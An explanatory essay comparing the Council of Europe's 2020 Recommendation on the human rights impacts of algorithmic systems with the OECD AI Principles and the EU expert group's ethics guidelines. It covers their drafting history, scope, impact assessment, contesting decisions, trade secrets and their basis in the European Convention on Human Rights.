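# The Council of Europe's 2020 Recommendation on algorithmic systems compared with the OECD AI Principles and the EU expert group's ethics guidelines

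## What are the three texts, and whom does each address?

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* is a set of guidelines for protecting human rights when governments and companies design, buy or use algorithmic systems. These systems range from e-mail spam filters to programs that help a court assess the risk an individual poses. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the Council's member states, adopted the Recommendation on 8 April 2020. A High-Level Expert Group (HLEG) set up by the European Commission had published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had adopted its principles on artificial intelligence on 22 May 2019. None of the three texts is legally binding.

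People compare the three texts because they cover many of the same topics in similar vocabulary (transparency, accountability, fairness), and because a ministry or a company in Europe could reasonably think that all three concern it. Many of their differences arise because different kinds of body wrote them for different readers.

### Three organisations

The Council of Europe is a separate organization from the European Union. Founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, it works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its 46 member states include every EU country as well as the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine. (It had 47 in April 2020; the Committee of Ministers ended Russia's membership in March 2022.) It cannot pass laws, but it drafts treaties that states can choose to join and addresses recommendations to governments. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention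 on Human Rights ("the Convention"). People who believe a member state has violated their Convention rights can take that state to the European Court of Human Rights.

The European Union can pass laws that apply directly in its 27 member states, and the European Commission proposes them. The HLEG Guidelines are advice from a group that the Commission convened, not law or Commission policy. The OECD, based in Paris, deals mainly with economic policy and has no human rights court. Its 38 members include the United States, Japan, Korea and Australia. Twenty-seven of the 38 also belong to the Council of Europe, so many governments supported both the OECD Principles and the Recommendation within eleven months.

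### How the texts came about

The Council of Europe began work before the OECD and the EU expert group and finished after both. Its drafting committee, MSI-AUT, had a mandate from 1 January 2018 to 31 December 2019. The terms of reference, in the Council of Europe's *Committee of Experts on Human Rights Dimensions of Automated Data Processing*, provided for 13 members, seven representing member states and six serving as independent experts. The EU and observer states such as the United States, Canada and Japan could attend without a vote. Besides preparing a possible standard on algorithms, the committee had to study the liability rules in defamation law. Most of the people listed in the Council of Europe's *Committee Members* (2018) held university posts. Luukas Ilves, of the Lisbon Council think tank, chaired the committee. Joe McNamee, a consultant from Ireland, and Pierluigi Perri, a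 professor of computer law in Milan, prepared the text as rapporteurs.

A first version, the Council of Europe's *Draft Recommendation of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2018), is dated 12 November 2018. It welcomed the ethical guidelines that others were then writing, but added that they could not replace the states' own task of embedding human rights obligations. This passage cannot be a reply to the HLEG's draft, which appeared five weeks later. The Council of Europe's *Invitation to comment by 19 August 2019* (2019) opened a revised draft of June 2019 to public comment.

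The committee received more than 50 sets of comments, including some from two departments of the European Commission, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2019) on the committee's last session, held on 23 and 24 September. Staff of Microsoft, Google and Amnesty International attended as the committee went through the text line by line, and the members agreed on it by consensus. The digital rights group Access Now and the Wikimedia Foundation had asked for an explicit mention of freedom of assembly, according to Access Now's *Experts are finished, politicians to deliver* (2019), and the adopted text contains one. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which had a legal adviser at the September meeting, reported that the final text incorporated its suggestions (ECNL, 2020).

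The experts' final draft became public on 4 November 2019, and the steering committee above MSI-AUT, made up of government representatives, circulated it the next day. The committee that oversees Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, replied on 21 November with the Council of Europe's *Opinion on the Draft Recommendation on the Human Rights Impact* (2019). The committee welcomed the central place of human rights impact assessments (documented studies of how a system may affect people's rights) and the provisions on contesting automated decisions. However, it objected that the security paragraph for companies dealt with outsiders and ignored the company's own staff. It also noted that consultation might have to go sector by sector, given the range of uses. Finally, it warned that the draft tied people's choice over consent to systems with "significant" human rights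 impacts, which could suggest that no such requirement applied to other systems.

The adopted text meets all three points. It names a company's own staff as a possible source of illegal access, adds consultation "at sector level where appropriate", and drops the limiting phrase about consent. The drafters kept their approach despite two other objections from the Convention 108 committee. The committee thought it wrong to have testers evaluate whether a system's goal was legitimate, since the law authorising the system should already have settled that. It also pointed out that consent is only one of several lawful grounds for processing personal data.

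Another late change concerns the threshold at which the text's duties apply. The experts' version, the Council of Europe's *Addressing the impacts of Algorithms on Human Rights*, said that many uses of algorithmic systems have minimal potential to harm an individual's rights and therefore trigger no duties. The version the Committee of Ministers adopted in April 2020 replaces that sentence with a statement that potential adverse impacts on individuals, groups or the population at large engage the duties of states and companies. This makes little logical difference, since a harmless system still triggers no duties, but officials can no longer cite a sentence that puts "many uses" outside the duties from the start. The Council of Europe's *Report of the 17th meeting* (2019), on the steering committee's session of 3 to 5 December, mentions only "minor adjustments" before the text went to the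 Committee of Ministers.

The OECD moved faster. In May 2018 its committee on digital economy policy decided to form an expert group, which grew to over 50 people from governments, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, according to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The committee turned the group's output into a draft, approved it in mid-March 2019 and sent it to the OECD Council, which adopted it at ministerial level on 22 May. In June the G20 leaders, meeting in Osaka, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's, which extended the wording to governments outside both organisations, including China's. The OECD has since amended its text twice. It replaced the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised parts of the substance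 in May 2024.

The Commission set up the HLEG as an independent body in June 2018 and asked it to write ethics guidelines and a separate set of policy and investment recommendations, as the group's coordinator recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019). No government had to approve the guidelines. The *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (European Commission, 2018) appeared on 18 December 2018, with a final version due in March. The draft received more than 500 comments, and the group presented the finished text on 8 April 2019.

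The Council of Europe's drafters certainly knew what the HLEG had written. Two people sat on both MSI-AUT and the HLEG: Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, and Karen Yeung, a professor of law and informatics at Birmingham. The overlap matters less than it might seem, because Floridi missed both MSI-AUT meetings in 2019, the year the committee settled the text. Yeung attended both and also wrote the committee's separate study on responsibility for harm from advanced digital technologies, so if ideas passed between the groups through a shared member, it was more likely her. There were two looser links: HLEG member Fanny Hidvegi worked at Access Now, which commented on the Council of Europe's draft, and the steering committee heard a briefing on the HLEG Guidelines at the same December meeting at which it approved the Recommendation.

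### Who is supposed to do what

Formally the Recommendation speaks to governments. Its main part consists of nine recommendations to them, such as reviewing their laws and giving supervisory bodies enough money and authority. The detail is in an appendix with three chapters. Chapter A sets out scope and context, chapter B the obligations of states, and chapter C the responsibilities of private companies. Chapters B and C run in parallel under the same six headings:

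- principles of general application
- data management
- analysis and modelling
- transparency, accountability and effective remedies
- precautionary measures
- research, innovation and public awareness

The split into states and companies was deliberate. According to the Council of Europe's *Rapport de réunion* (2019), MSI-AUT decided at its March 2019 meeting that the chapter on states should distinguish a state's duties for systems it builds or buys for itself from its duties as a lawmaker for everyone else's systems. It also wanted the drafters to check that the two chapters were consistent. Chapter C extends six paragraphs of chapter B to companies, including those on testing and on making automated decisions recognisable as such, whether or not the state has legislated on the matter. Chapter A adds a warning about uses that are neither clearly public nor clearly private, such as when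 a ministry outsources part of a service to a contractor who relies on subcontractors.

The OECD AI Principles divide responsibilities differently, between "AI actors" and governments. In the 2019 version, the five principles concern inclusive and sustainable growth, fairness and other human-centred values, openness about AI systems and their results, the safety and security of the systems, and accountability. Most of the duties under them fall on AI actors, meaning anyone who plays an active role in the life cycle of an AI system, including those who deploy or operate one. Both a ministry that runs a system and the firm that sold it are therefore AI actors. Five further recommendations address governments alone and cover research funding, a digital ecosystem, an enabling policy environment, skills and the labour market, and international co-operation. They treat governments as investors,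 rule-makers and trainers of workers. No section deals specifically with governments as users of AI who hold power over the people they serve, so only the general principles cover that role.

The HLEG Guidelines go from the abstract to the practical in three steps. Four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) lead to seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) sets out in this order:

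- people stay in control of the system and can make their own informed choices
- the system is reliable, secure and safe
- personal data is protected and all data is properly managed
- people can find out how the system works and know when they are dealing with one
- the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone
- society and the environment benefit
- someone is responsible for the system and its results, and people can get redress

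An assessment list then turns the requirements into questions an organisation can ask itself. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) describes the list as "primarily addressed to developers and deployers of AI systems". Organisations tested it from June to December 2019, and the group issued a revised version in July 2020. A public agency can use the list like any other deployer. The HLEG put most of its policy advice for governments in its other document, the policy and investment recommendations of June 2019, so the absence of a chapter on states in the guidelines is not necessarily an oversight.

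If a ministry hires a software firm to automate decisions on housing aid, the Recommendation sets out different duties for each, the ministry's in chapter B and the firm's in chapter C. Under the OECD Principles, both are AI actors and share one list, which applies according to their roles. With the HLEG Guidelines, the firm's engineers and the ministry's project team could work through the same questions together.

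### Algorithmic system or AI system?

All of this matters only if the text covers the software. Suppose the housing program takes a household's income, rent and number of children, applies thresholds that programmers copied from the statute, and grants or refuses the benefit. It does not learn from data, and the same inputs always give the same answer. It can still wrong thousands of families at once if a programmer misread the statute.

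The Council of Europe's Recommendation covers fixed formulas as well as systems that learn. It defines algorithmic systems as applications that perform one or more tasks from a long list, including sorting, classifying and decision making. These applications "often" use mathematical optimisation, so it isn't a requirement. Later paragraphs mention systems that run on "generalised rules or procedures" and systems "whether learning or non-learning". Given that plain mention of non-learning systems, it seems a weak objection that a fixed formula can't provide the "adaptive services at scale and in real time" described in another sentence. The breadth was deliberate. The 2018 draft opened with data analytics and machine learning, but at the March 2019 meeting MSI-AUT insisted that the scope also include other automated processes and decisions.

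The HLEG, which published a separate paper on its definition, defines an AI system as one that people have designed to pursue a complex goal by perceiving its environment through data, reasoning about what it perceives and deciding on the best action. The system may use symbolic rules or learn a numerical model, so the calculator is not excluded just because it does not learn. It is less clear whether the calculator has a "complex goal" or decides on the "best action". An expert system that weighs hundreds of interacting rules would probably qualify, while a program that compares an income with a threshold probably would not, though the wording makes this debatable.

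The OECD's 2019 wording was looser. It defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for human-defined objectives, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Read literally, that includes the benefits calculator and much other ordinary software. The 2023 wording, which appears in the current edition of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), describes a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The calculator doesn't do this, because its programmers specified how it generates its output.

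It is less clear whether the OECD meant to exclude such programs. Its stated aims for the change include covering generative AI and systems that evolve after deployment, but not narrowing the scope. Engineers also use "inference" loosely for any step from input to output, and in that sense the definition would still cover the calculator. However, the EU's AI Act of 2024, whose definition closely follows the OECD's 2023 wording, has a recital that excludes systems running on rules defined only by people. A welfare office now has a reasonable argument that the OECD Principles do not cover its calculator, which would have been hard to argue in 2019.

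## Where do the texts agree, and what does only the Recommendation ask for?

The three texts agree on most of what matters to someone affected by a computer's decision. Under all three, people should know that software is involved and be able to get an explanation, the data should not build in discrimination, and somebody should answer for mistakes. In the table, B.4.1 refers to paragraph 4.1 of chapter B in the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems* (2020), and 1.3 refers to a principle in the OECD's 2019 wording. The HLEG numbers follow the order of the seven requirements in the EU expert group's guidelines.

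| Topic | Recommendation (2020) | OECD Principles (2019 wording) | HLEG Guidelines (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | B.4.1, B.4.2, C.4.1, C.4.3 | 1.3 | Requirement 4 |
| Human oversight | A.15, B.4.3, C.4.2 | 1.2(b) | Requirement 1 |
| Fairness | B.2.2, B.3.5, C.1.4 | 1.2(a) | Requirement 5 |
| Privacy | B.2.1, B.3.2, C.2.1, C.2.2 | 1.2(a), 1.4(c) | Requirement 3 |
| Robustness | B.3.2 to B.3.4, C.3.3 | 1.4(a) | Requirement 2 |
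| Accountability | B.1.1, B.4.4 to B.4.6, C.4.4 | 1.5 | Requirement 7 |
| Environmental effects | Main part, point 8; B.6.3 | 1.1 | Requirement 6 |

Clauses in the same row can still differ a good deal. The OECD's 2019 Principles cover accountability in one sentence, under which AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other principles, according to their roles and the context. The Recommendation also covers who hears a complaint and what happens next. Independent institutions should track how many people contest a system's decisions and on what grounds, authorities should publish that information, and people should still be able to go to court.

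The HLEG guidelines treat human oversight more carefully than the Recommendation does. According to the European Commission's summary, they distinguish "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and "human-in-command" approaches. Roughly, these mean that a person can intervene in each decision, monitors the system as it runs, or decides whether and when to use it. The Recommendation has no comparable paragraph and mostly provides for human involvement after a decision, when someone complains.

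All three texts address the environment, but the OECD's 2019 wording does not mention the electricity that AI itself consumes. It lists protecting natural environments among the good outcomes that AI should serve. Under point 8 of the Recommendation, governments should take account of the environmental impact of large-scale digital services and optimise their use of energy and natural resources. The HLEG also wanted developers to examine the energy they use to train a model.

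### What the OECD added in 2024

The OECD's current wording includes provisions that did not exist when the Committee of Ministers adopted the Recommendation, so using it to compare the texts would be misleading. The clearest example is 1.4(b), which the OECD added in May 2024. It says mechanisms should be in place, as appropriate, so that people can override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The closest text in the 2019 version is the definition of the AI life cycle, which says that the decision to retire a system may come at any point during operation but puts no duty on anyone.

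The same revision changed "capacity for human determination" to "human agency and oversight" and extended that safeguard to intentional or unintentional misuse. It added misinformation amplified by AI and an explicit reference to environmental sustainability. In 2019, the list of risks that AI actors should manage named privacy, digital security, safety and bias. It now also covers human rights in general, labour rights and intellectual property rights, and AI actors should adopt "responsible business conduct" in dealing with these risks. This brings the OECD somewhat closer to the Recommendation.

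One 2024 change arguably weakened the OECD Principles. Under the 2019 version, people adversely affected by a system should be able to challenge its outcome using plain, easy-to-understand information about the factors and logic behind it. The 2024 version offers plain information to everyone affected, but only "where feasible and useful", and its separate clause on challenges no longer requires the information to be plain. The practical effect may be small, because both versions also let the context and the state of the art limit what AI actors should provide.

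### Impact assessment and outside review

The human rights impact assessment is the most laborious thing the Recommendation asks for. It calls for assessment procedures for every system that could significantly affect human rights, and says states should make assessments mandatory for high-risk systems (B.5.1). Independent experts should then review and inspect the assessments of high-risk systems (B.5.3).

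Under A.11, a use is high-risk if it can have serious consequences for individuals, or if people have no alternative to the system and an infringement of their rights is therefore particularly likely. The housing-aid program qualifies because a family that loses its benefit faces a serious consequence and can't apply to another ministry instead.

The Recommendation does not list high-risk uses, so someone has to judge whether a use is high-risk before the compulsory assessment begins. Severity, scale and likelihood should guide that judgement (A.9), but an agency that wants to avoid the assessment can decide that its own use is not high-risk.

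Once the duty applies, assessments are due before the ministry buys the system, during development, at regular milestones and throughout its use (B.5.2). For a high-risk system, the assessment should also cover how the software may transform existing institutions. In the housing example, that could mean asking whether caseworkers will still have the time and authority to help a family whose circumstances fit none of the program's categories, a question most software reviews don't include. States should publish the assessments they carry out or commission, and should include affected people "as actors with real decision-making power, where appropriate". The qualifier "where appropriate" considerably weakens the call to include them.

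The Recommendation asks less of companies than of states. It says they should publish the results of assessments of high-risk systems, except where the law protects secrecy, and submit those systems to regular independent review.

The nearest OECD provision in 2019 was 1.4(c), on systematic and continuous risk management in each phase of the life cycle. It covers all AI systems, not only those with significant impacts, but it does not require the AI actor to publish anything or let an outsider check the work.

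The HLEG came much closer. Its guidelines provide for a fundamental rights impact assessment before the development of any system that may harm those rights. This includes examining whether the organisation can reduce the risks or justify them as necessary in a democratic society. The guidelines also call for independent auditors to be able to examine applications that affect fundamental rights. Inside Global Tech's *AI Update EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment* (2020) reports that the revised checklist of July 2020 places the rights assessment before the self-assessment on the seven requirements. One question in the rights assessment is whether the organisation has processes to test for and correct infringements of freedom of expression or assembly. The Recommendation adds a call for states to make rights assessments compulsory, have outside experts review every high-risk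 case, and let the public read what the state found.

### When a system should not run at all

Suppose the ministry's assessment finds that the program wrongly refuses far more disabled applicants than others, and nobody can find a fix. Under B.5.4, no public authority should use a system whose assessment shows significant human rights risks that cannot be mitigated. An authority already running such a system should stop at least until it has taken adequate measures. "Adequate" appears only in the sentence about running systems, so an official could argue that any small reduction in risk is enough to launch a new one. That reading seems strained, since it would make starting a harmful system easier than continuing it.

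This ban applies only to public authorities. The corresponding paragraph for companies calls for suspending related activities "where appropriate". However, the paragraph on testing (B.3.3) is one of those that also apply to companies. If testing reveals significant restrictions on human rights, a company must correct them immediately, and suspend the system if that fails. A company that reads only the chapter addressed to companies could easily miss this requirement, because that chapter cites the paragraph only by number.

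A.15 goes further, though it appears in the introductory paragraphs on scope and context rather than under "precautionary measures", where readers would look for it. States should "require the refusal of certain systems" when deployment leads to high risks of irreversible damage, or when a system is so opaque that human control and oversight become impractical. The wording is not limited to public authorities, and states need not wait for an impact assessment to find a problem. But A.15 does not list specific systems, and it does not rule out every system whose workings nobody can trace. An opaque model that suggests which housing files to check first could be allowed if caseworkers can realistically notice and correct its errors. B.5.7 leaves the choice of which areas to keep entirely free of algorithmic decisions to public debate, which states should support.

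The HLEG guidelines contain a counterpart to B.5.4. Their passage on trade-offs between requirements says that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the development, deployment and use of the system should not proceed in that form. This is wider in scope than B.5.4 because it includes development and covers companies as well as public bodies. However, the organisation decides for itself what is ethically acceptable, while B.5.4 ties the decision to a documented finding about rights, which independent experts will have reviewed if the system is high-risk. The HLEG guidelines also identify certain uses as critical concerns, including the scoring of citizens and lethal autonomous weapons, but do not call for a ban on them.

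The OECD's 2019 wording had nothing comparable. Under Principle 1.4(a), systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk", which implies that some should not run, but no clause covers what to do with a system that is safe but unjust.

### Contesting a decision

Under B.4.3, a family whose application the program has refused can get a timely and readable explanation of the system's process and reasoning, be heard, have the decision thoroughly reviewed, and obtain a decision that is not automated. Groups as well as individuals can contest decisions. The process should be affordable, and nobody can waive the right to contest, so a ministry could not add a waiver box to the application form. Companies should keep human reviewers accessible (C.4.2) and leave waivers of rights out of their terms of service (C.4.4).

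Under 1.3(iv) of the OECD's 2019 text, AI actors should give people enough information to challenge an outcome. The text doesn't specify who will hear the challenge, or whether that will be a person. The HLEG's idea of fairness included being able to contest decisions and seek redress against both the system and the people operating it. The HLEG also referred to the right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. It had less need to spell out this right for EU readers because the right comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

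The Recommendation may reach further than the GDPR in the common case where a program recommends a refusal and a caseworker signs it. The GDPR's right concerns decisions based *solely* on automated processing. B.4.3 covers "relevant determinations and decisions", and the paragraph before it explicitly includes decisions that an algorithm only aided. What would count as a non-automated decision is less clear here, since a person has already signed the first one. Presumably a second official would have to review the file without the program's recommendation, though the text leaves this to states.

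### Trade secrets and obfuscation

Suppose the ministry bought its program from a supplier that refuses to disclose how it works. Under B.4.1, laws on intellectual property and trade secrets should not prevent transparency, and neither states nor companies should try to use them to do so. B.5.2 adds that confidentiality should not get in the way of an effective impact assessment. The supplier does not have to publish its source code, however. B.4.1 calls for "appropriate" transparency, in proportion to how severe the harm to rights could be, and C.5.3 lets companies put legally protected secrets in a confidential appendix that supervisory authorities can read but competitors and the press cannot.

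The HLEG leaned towards the supplier. Its guidelines say that auditability does not necessarily require information about business models and intellectual property to be openly available, although auditors should still be able to do their work. The two positions may not differ much in practice, since both would give inspectors access while withholding some details from the public. The OECD's 2019 principles call for "responsible disclosure" and "meaningful information, appropriate to the context", but do not specify what happens when a supplier objects.

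The Recommendation's oddest provision, B.2.1, treats deliberate efforts to make oneself "illegible to automation", including through obfuscation, as a valid exercise of control over one's own data. Someone might wear make-up that confuses facial recognition, or install a browser extension that hides real searches among fake ones. The law may restrict such efforts where that is necessary in a democratic society, so the provision does not protect an applicant who disguises income from the benefits office. It also applies to companies. On a natural reading, a platform that closes accounts merely because their owners block its tracking would be acting against it.

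Neither of the other texts has anything similar. The OECD names privacy among the values that AI actors should respect, and the HLEG has a requirement on privacy and data governance, but both cover how organisations should treat data, not what people may do to spoil it. The HLEG's section on robustness discusses manipulated data as a form of attack, as does the Recommendation, which in A.9 lists adversarial machine learning (feeding a system inputs designed to fool it) among the risks to assess. A patterned scarf that defeats a camera could fall under both paragraphs, and the Recommendation gives no rule for telling a protester from an attacker beyond the general test for restricting rights.

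### Where the other two go further

The Recommendation says little about economics. The OECD Principles say governments should consider long-term public investment in research and in open, representative datasets, as well as data trusts (bodies that manage shared data on behalf of others) and controlled environments for testing new systems. For workers, the Principles call for training throughout working life, support for those who lose their jobs and a fair share of the benefits. The Recommendation mentions labour standards and tax incentives for technology that promotes rights, but only the OECD text has a clause that would cover caseworkers made redundant by the housing program.

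Engineers will get more from the HLEG's guidelines than from the Recommendation. B.3.3 of the Recommendation requires regular testing "against state-of-the-art standards" but doesn't explain how to do it. The HLEG described technical methods, such as building rules into a system's architecture that the system must never break, using teams that deliberately try to make it fail, and defining indicators of service quality. It also asked for a fallback plan. A project team can use the HLEG's assessment list right away, but would have to write its own questions before it could use the Recommendation in the same way.

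### National strategies of the same years

While these bodies were drafting, governments were writing AI strategies that gave rights much less space. Germany's strategy of November 2018 gave them more than most. It planned about €3 billion of spending up to 2025, and it named violations of personal freedoms, loss of control over one's data and discrimination among the potential risks of AI. For developing common guidelines, it favoured "existing forums such as the OECD, G7, G20 and the United Nations". These examples did not include the Council of Europe, although MSI-AUT finished its first draft that same month.

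The UK's AI Sector Deal of April 2018 was a nearly £1 billion industrial policy for research, skills, infrastructure and business. It addressed ethical questions mainly through a new advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. In the United States, Executive Order 13859 of February 2019 was mainly about maintaining American leadership in AI. It directed agencies to protect "civil liberties, privacy, and American values", a phrase that overlaps with human rights but doesn't refer to any international standard.

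*National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights* (Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger, 2020) examined 29 national and two regional strategies, all but a few of them adopted before 2020. The London organisation Global Partners Digital and a policy centre at Stanford University carried out the review, which Canada's foreign ministry commissioned. A majority of the strategies mentioned human rights, usually in passing. Counting the regional strategies, 14 referred to privacy, 12 to equality or non-discrimination, four to an effective remedy, three to freedom of thought, expression or access to information, and two to the right to work.

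Germany appears under privacy and equality. The UK's Sector Deal was reviewed but appears under none of the five headings. The review included no American strategy, although *Governments Aren't Yet Serious About AI's Risk to Human Rights*, a Stanford HAI article about the review, counts the United States among the governments that had one. According to the article, almost none of the strategies offered more than "a polite nod to human rights".

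These counts probably make the strategies look stronger on human rights than they are. China and Qatar are both counted as mentioning privacy, and Bradley and colleagues caution that a mention of privacy does not amount to a human rights approach. For Australia and Malta they counted separate ethics documents, so only the Danish and Dutch strategies themselves referred to an effective remedy. They also found that governments were often specific about research money and talent but vague about how they would protect people. People they interviewed said that certain governments take human rights for granted as a basis for policy, which may explain why some European strategies do not mention them, but Bradley and colleagues still considered the omission a problem.

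Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger (2021), in the second edition of *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights*, extended the review to strategies adopted before March 2021. References to privacy rose to 15 and references to equality to 14, while references to effective remedy stayed at four. By then, governments had had less than eleven months to act on the Recommendation, which was too little time for most to rewrite a strategy.

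## What difference does it make that the Recommendation rests on binding rights?

The Recommendation is not legally binding, but it explains how duties that already bind the member states apply when a ministry or a company uses an algorithmic system. A government that violates the Convention breaks the law and may have to answer for it at the European Court of Human Rights. The OECD has no human rights treaty on which to base a similar text. The EU has a binding Charter of Fundamental Rights, but the Commission asked the HLEG for ethics guidelines, not for an account of what the Charter requires.

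### Three kinds of soft law

All three texts are soft law, meaning official texts that are not legally binding but can guide governments and courts. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted the Recommendation under Article 15(b) of the organisation's Statute, its founding treaty. That article allows the Committee to make recommendations to governments and ask what they have done in response, but gives it no power to compel them to act.

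The OECD Principles have much the same status. They are a recommendation under Article 5(b) of the OECD's founding convention of 1960. The OECD could instead have adopted a decision under Article 5(a), which would have bound its members. Its follow-up is a little firmer than the Council of Europe's, because the OECD Council instructed its digital policy committee to report on implementation after five years, which the committee did in 2024.

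The HLEG Guidelines have the weakest formal status of the three documents. This doesn't make their advice worse, but a lawyer can't tell a judge that a government agreed to it.

### From the Convention to the software

The legal argument behind the Recommendation has three steps. The first is that states must not themselves violate Convention rights. This duty applies whether an official or a program takes the decision, and the preamble says it covers violations "through algorithmic systems".

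Second, states also have positive obligations, which are duties to protect people's rights, including against private parties. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), somebody had placed an advertisement on a dating site in 1999 in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish law gave the courts no way to make the internet provider identify the person responsible. The Court held that Finland had violated the boy's right to private life under Article 8, although no Finnish official was involved in the advertisement. The same reasoning could apply to a state whose laws give people no protection against a bank's or an employer's software.

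The third step is Article 13, which entitles anyone with an arguable claim that a state has violated their Convention rights to an effective remedy before a national authority. In B.4.5, the Recommendation applies Article 13, together with Article 6 on fair trials and Article 14 on discrimination, to claims about algorithmic systems.

The Recommendation derives its detailed provisions from these rights. For example, if people must have an effective remedy, and they can't effectively contest a decision without knowing how it was made, then the state must ensure that they can get an explanation. A court could accept or reject this inference. Some provisions also follow much less directly from the treaty than others. The duty to hear a complaint follows almost directly from Article 13, while deriving the duty to assess a system's effects before buying it takes several more steps.

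Such steps are necessary because most of the Convention's provisions were deliberately written in very abstract terms. The Council of Europe's Steering Committee for Human Rights, a body of government representatives, made this point in a 2020 report on the Convention's place in international law. Ethics guidelines cannot replace these steps, as the Recommendation's drafters noted in 2018. In the words of the adopted preamble, such guidelines "do not relieve" member states of their obligations as the Convention's primary guardians.

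### How a court can use a text that does not bind

The leading case on this concerns a Turkish civil servants' union, Tüm Bel Sen, which had signed a collective agreement with the municipality of Gaziantep. In 1995 Turkey's Court of Cassation ruled that the union had lacked legal personality when it was founded. This voided the agreement, and the members had to pay back what they had gained from it. When two of the people affected complained to the European Court of Human Rights, the Turkish government objected that the Strasbourg court could not rely on parts of the European Social Charter that Turkey had never accepted.

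In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), the Grand Chamber, the Court's 17-judge formation for its most important cases, rejected this objection. It held that the Court "can and must" take account of international law outside the Convention when it defines the Convention's terms. The state in question need not have ratified the other texts, as long as they show common ground in modern societies. The judges noted that the Court had repeatedly used recommendations of the Committee of Ministers in this way, even though they are not binding. They then cited one from 2000 on public officials to support civil servants' right to join unions, and found that Turkey had violated the freedom of association.

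This may be of limited help to a claimant's lawyer. The recommendation of 2000 was backed by several labour treaties and the practice of every state party to the Convention, so it probably didn't decide anything by itself. Far less national practice supported the text on algorithmic systems when the Committee of Ministers adopted it in 2020. The judgment also says only that a consensus "may" be a relevant consideration.

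Governments have also had reservations about the method. The Steering Committee for Human Rights observed that the approach in *Demir* may conflict with the general law of treaties, under which judges consider the rules that apply between the parties. It wanted the Court to base any finding of a European consensus on a comprehensive analysis of state practice, and to reach results that states can predict. It also recalled *Johnston and Others v. Ireland* (1986), in which the Court refused to read into the Convention a right to divorce that had not been there from the outset. A claimant who cites the Recommendation to show what a fair hearing requires therefore has a stronger case than one who cites it for a free-standing right to confuse facial recognition cameras.

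The Court in Strasbourg could also consider the OECD Principles and the HLEG Guidelines. It has drawn on the opinions of expert bodies, and on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights before the Charter became binding. The Recommendation has a stronger, though not exclusive, claim to the Court's attention because it comes from the governments that the Convention binds and is about the Convention.

### Companies

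Companies cannot be sued at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, but *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (Lane, 2022), a study of 99 laws, strategies and guidelines, describes two ways human rights law still reaches them. The first is through states, whose positive obligations may require them to regulate businesses. Judgments on these obligations rarely spell out what a company should have done, so they give limited help to a firm that wants to comply. The second is through soft law, above all the UN Guiding Principles of 2011, under which companies should commit to respecting human rights, look for and deal with the harm they may cause (human rights due diligence), and put right the harm they do cause.

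Point 3 of the Recommendation's main part says governments should use legislation and supervision to ensure that companies both obey the law and meet their responsibilities under the UN Guiding Principles. Under C.1.1, those responsibilities exist whether or not a state is able or willing to do its own part. They describe what companies ought to do, but a victim could not enforce them in a country with no relevant legislation.

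Lane found point 3 the most explicit reference to the human rights responsibilities of businesses in any of the regional texts in the study, but judged the standards relatively vague. They seemed less detailed than the Toronto Declaration, published by Access Now and Amnesty International in 2018, on discrimination by machine learning systems. That judgment is a little harsh on chapter C, which includes fairly specific provisions on independent review and complaints, but the chapter does not explain to a software firm how to carry out due diligence. For that, Lane points to the OECD's 2021 guidance, arguably the most detailed at the international level on what the private sector should do.

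### Rights in the other two texts

The other two bodies also considered human rights. According to the European Commission's summary, the HLEG held that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. Its guidelines deal only with the last two, on the assumption that everyone must obey the law anyway. They also describe respect for fundamental rights as the most promising foundation for ethical principles in AI. So the HLEG started from nearly the same premise as MSI-AUT. But a project team answering a question about fairness on the HLEG's checklist cannot tell which article of which treaty is at stake, or which court would hear the case.

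The preamble to the OECD AI Principles cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, and principle 1.2 has stated since 2019 that AI actors should respect human rights. This principle applies to companies directly rather than through the state. However, the Universal Declaration is not a treaty and has no court to enforce it.

### A fraud score that nobody can check

Suppose a ministry buys a tool that scores benefit claimants for their risk of fraud. The vendor refuses to disclose the model, even to the ministry. The tool gives a high score to a woman who has done nothing wrong, the ministry stops her payments, and she sues.

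Her case would rest on the Convention, as far as national law lets judges apply it. She could argue under Article 6 that she can't have a fair hearing if neither she nor the judge can examine the main evidence against her, and under Article 8 that the ministry has intruded on her private life without adequate safeguards. If she can show that the tool flags single mothers more often than other people, she could add a claim of discrimination under Article 14.

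The Recommendation would help her show what these articles require. She could cite B.4.1 against the vendor's secrecy, B.4.3 on explanations, and B.5.2, under which the ministry should have assessed the tool before buying it. The ministry could not easily blame the vendor, because these provisions cover systems that others build or run for the state. It would probably reply that the text is not binding, that it calls only for "appropriate" transparency, and that fraudsters could exploit a published model. A judge might take the last point seriously and let an independent expert examine the model in confidence. The Recommendation wouldn't decide the case, but the ministry would have to explain why it fell short of a standard adopted by the Committee of Ministers, where its own government sits.

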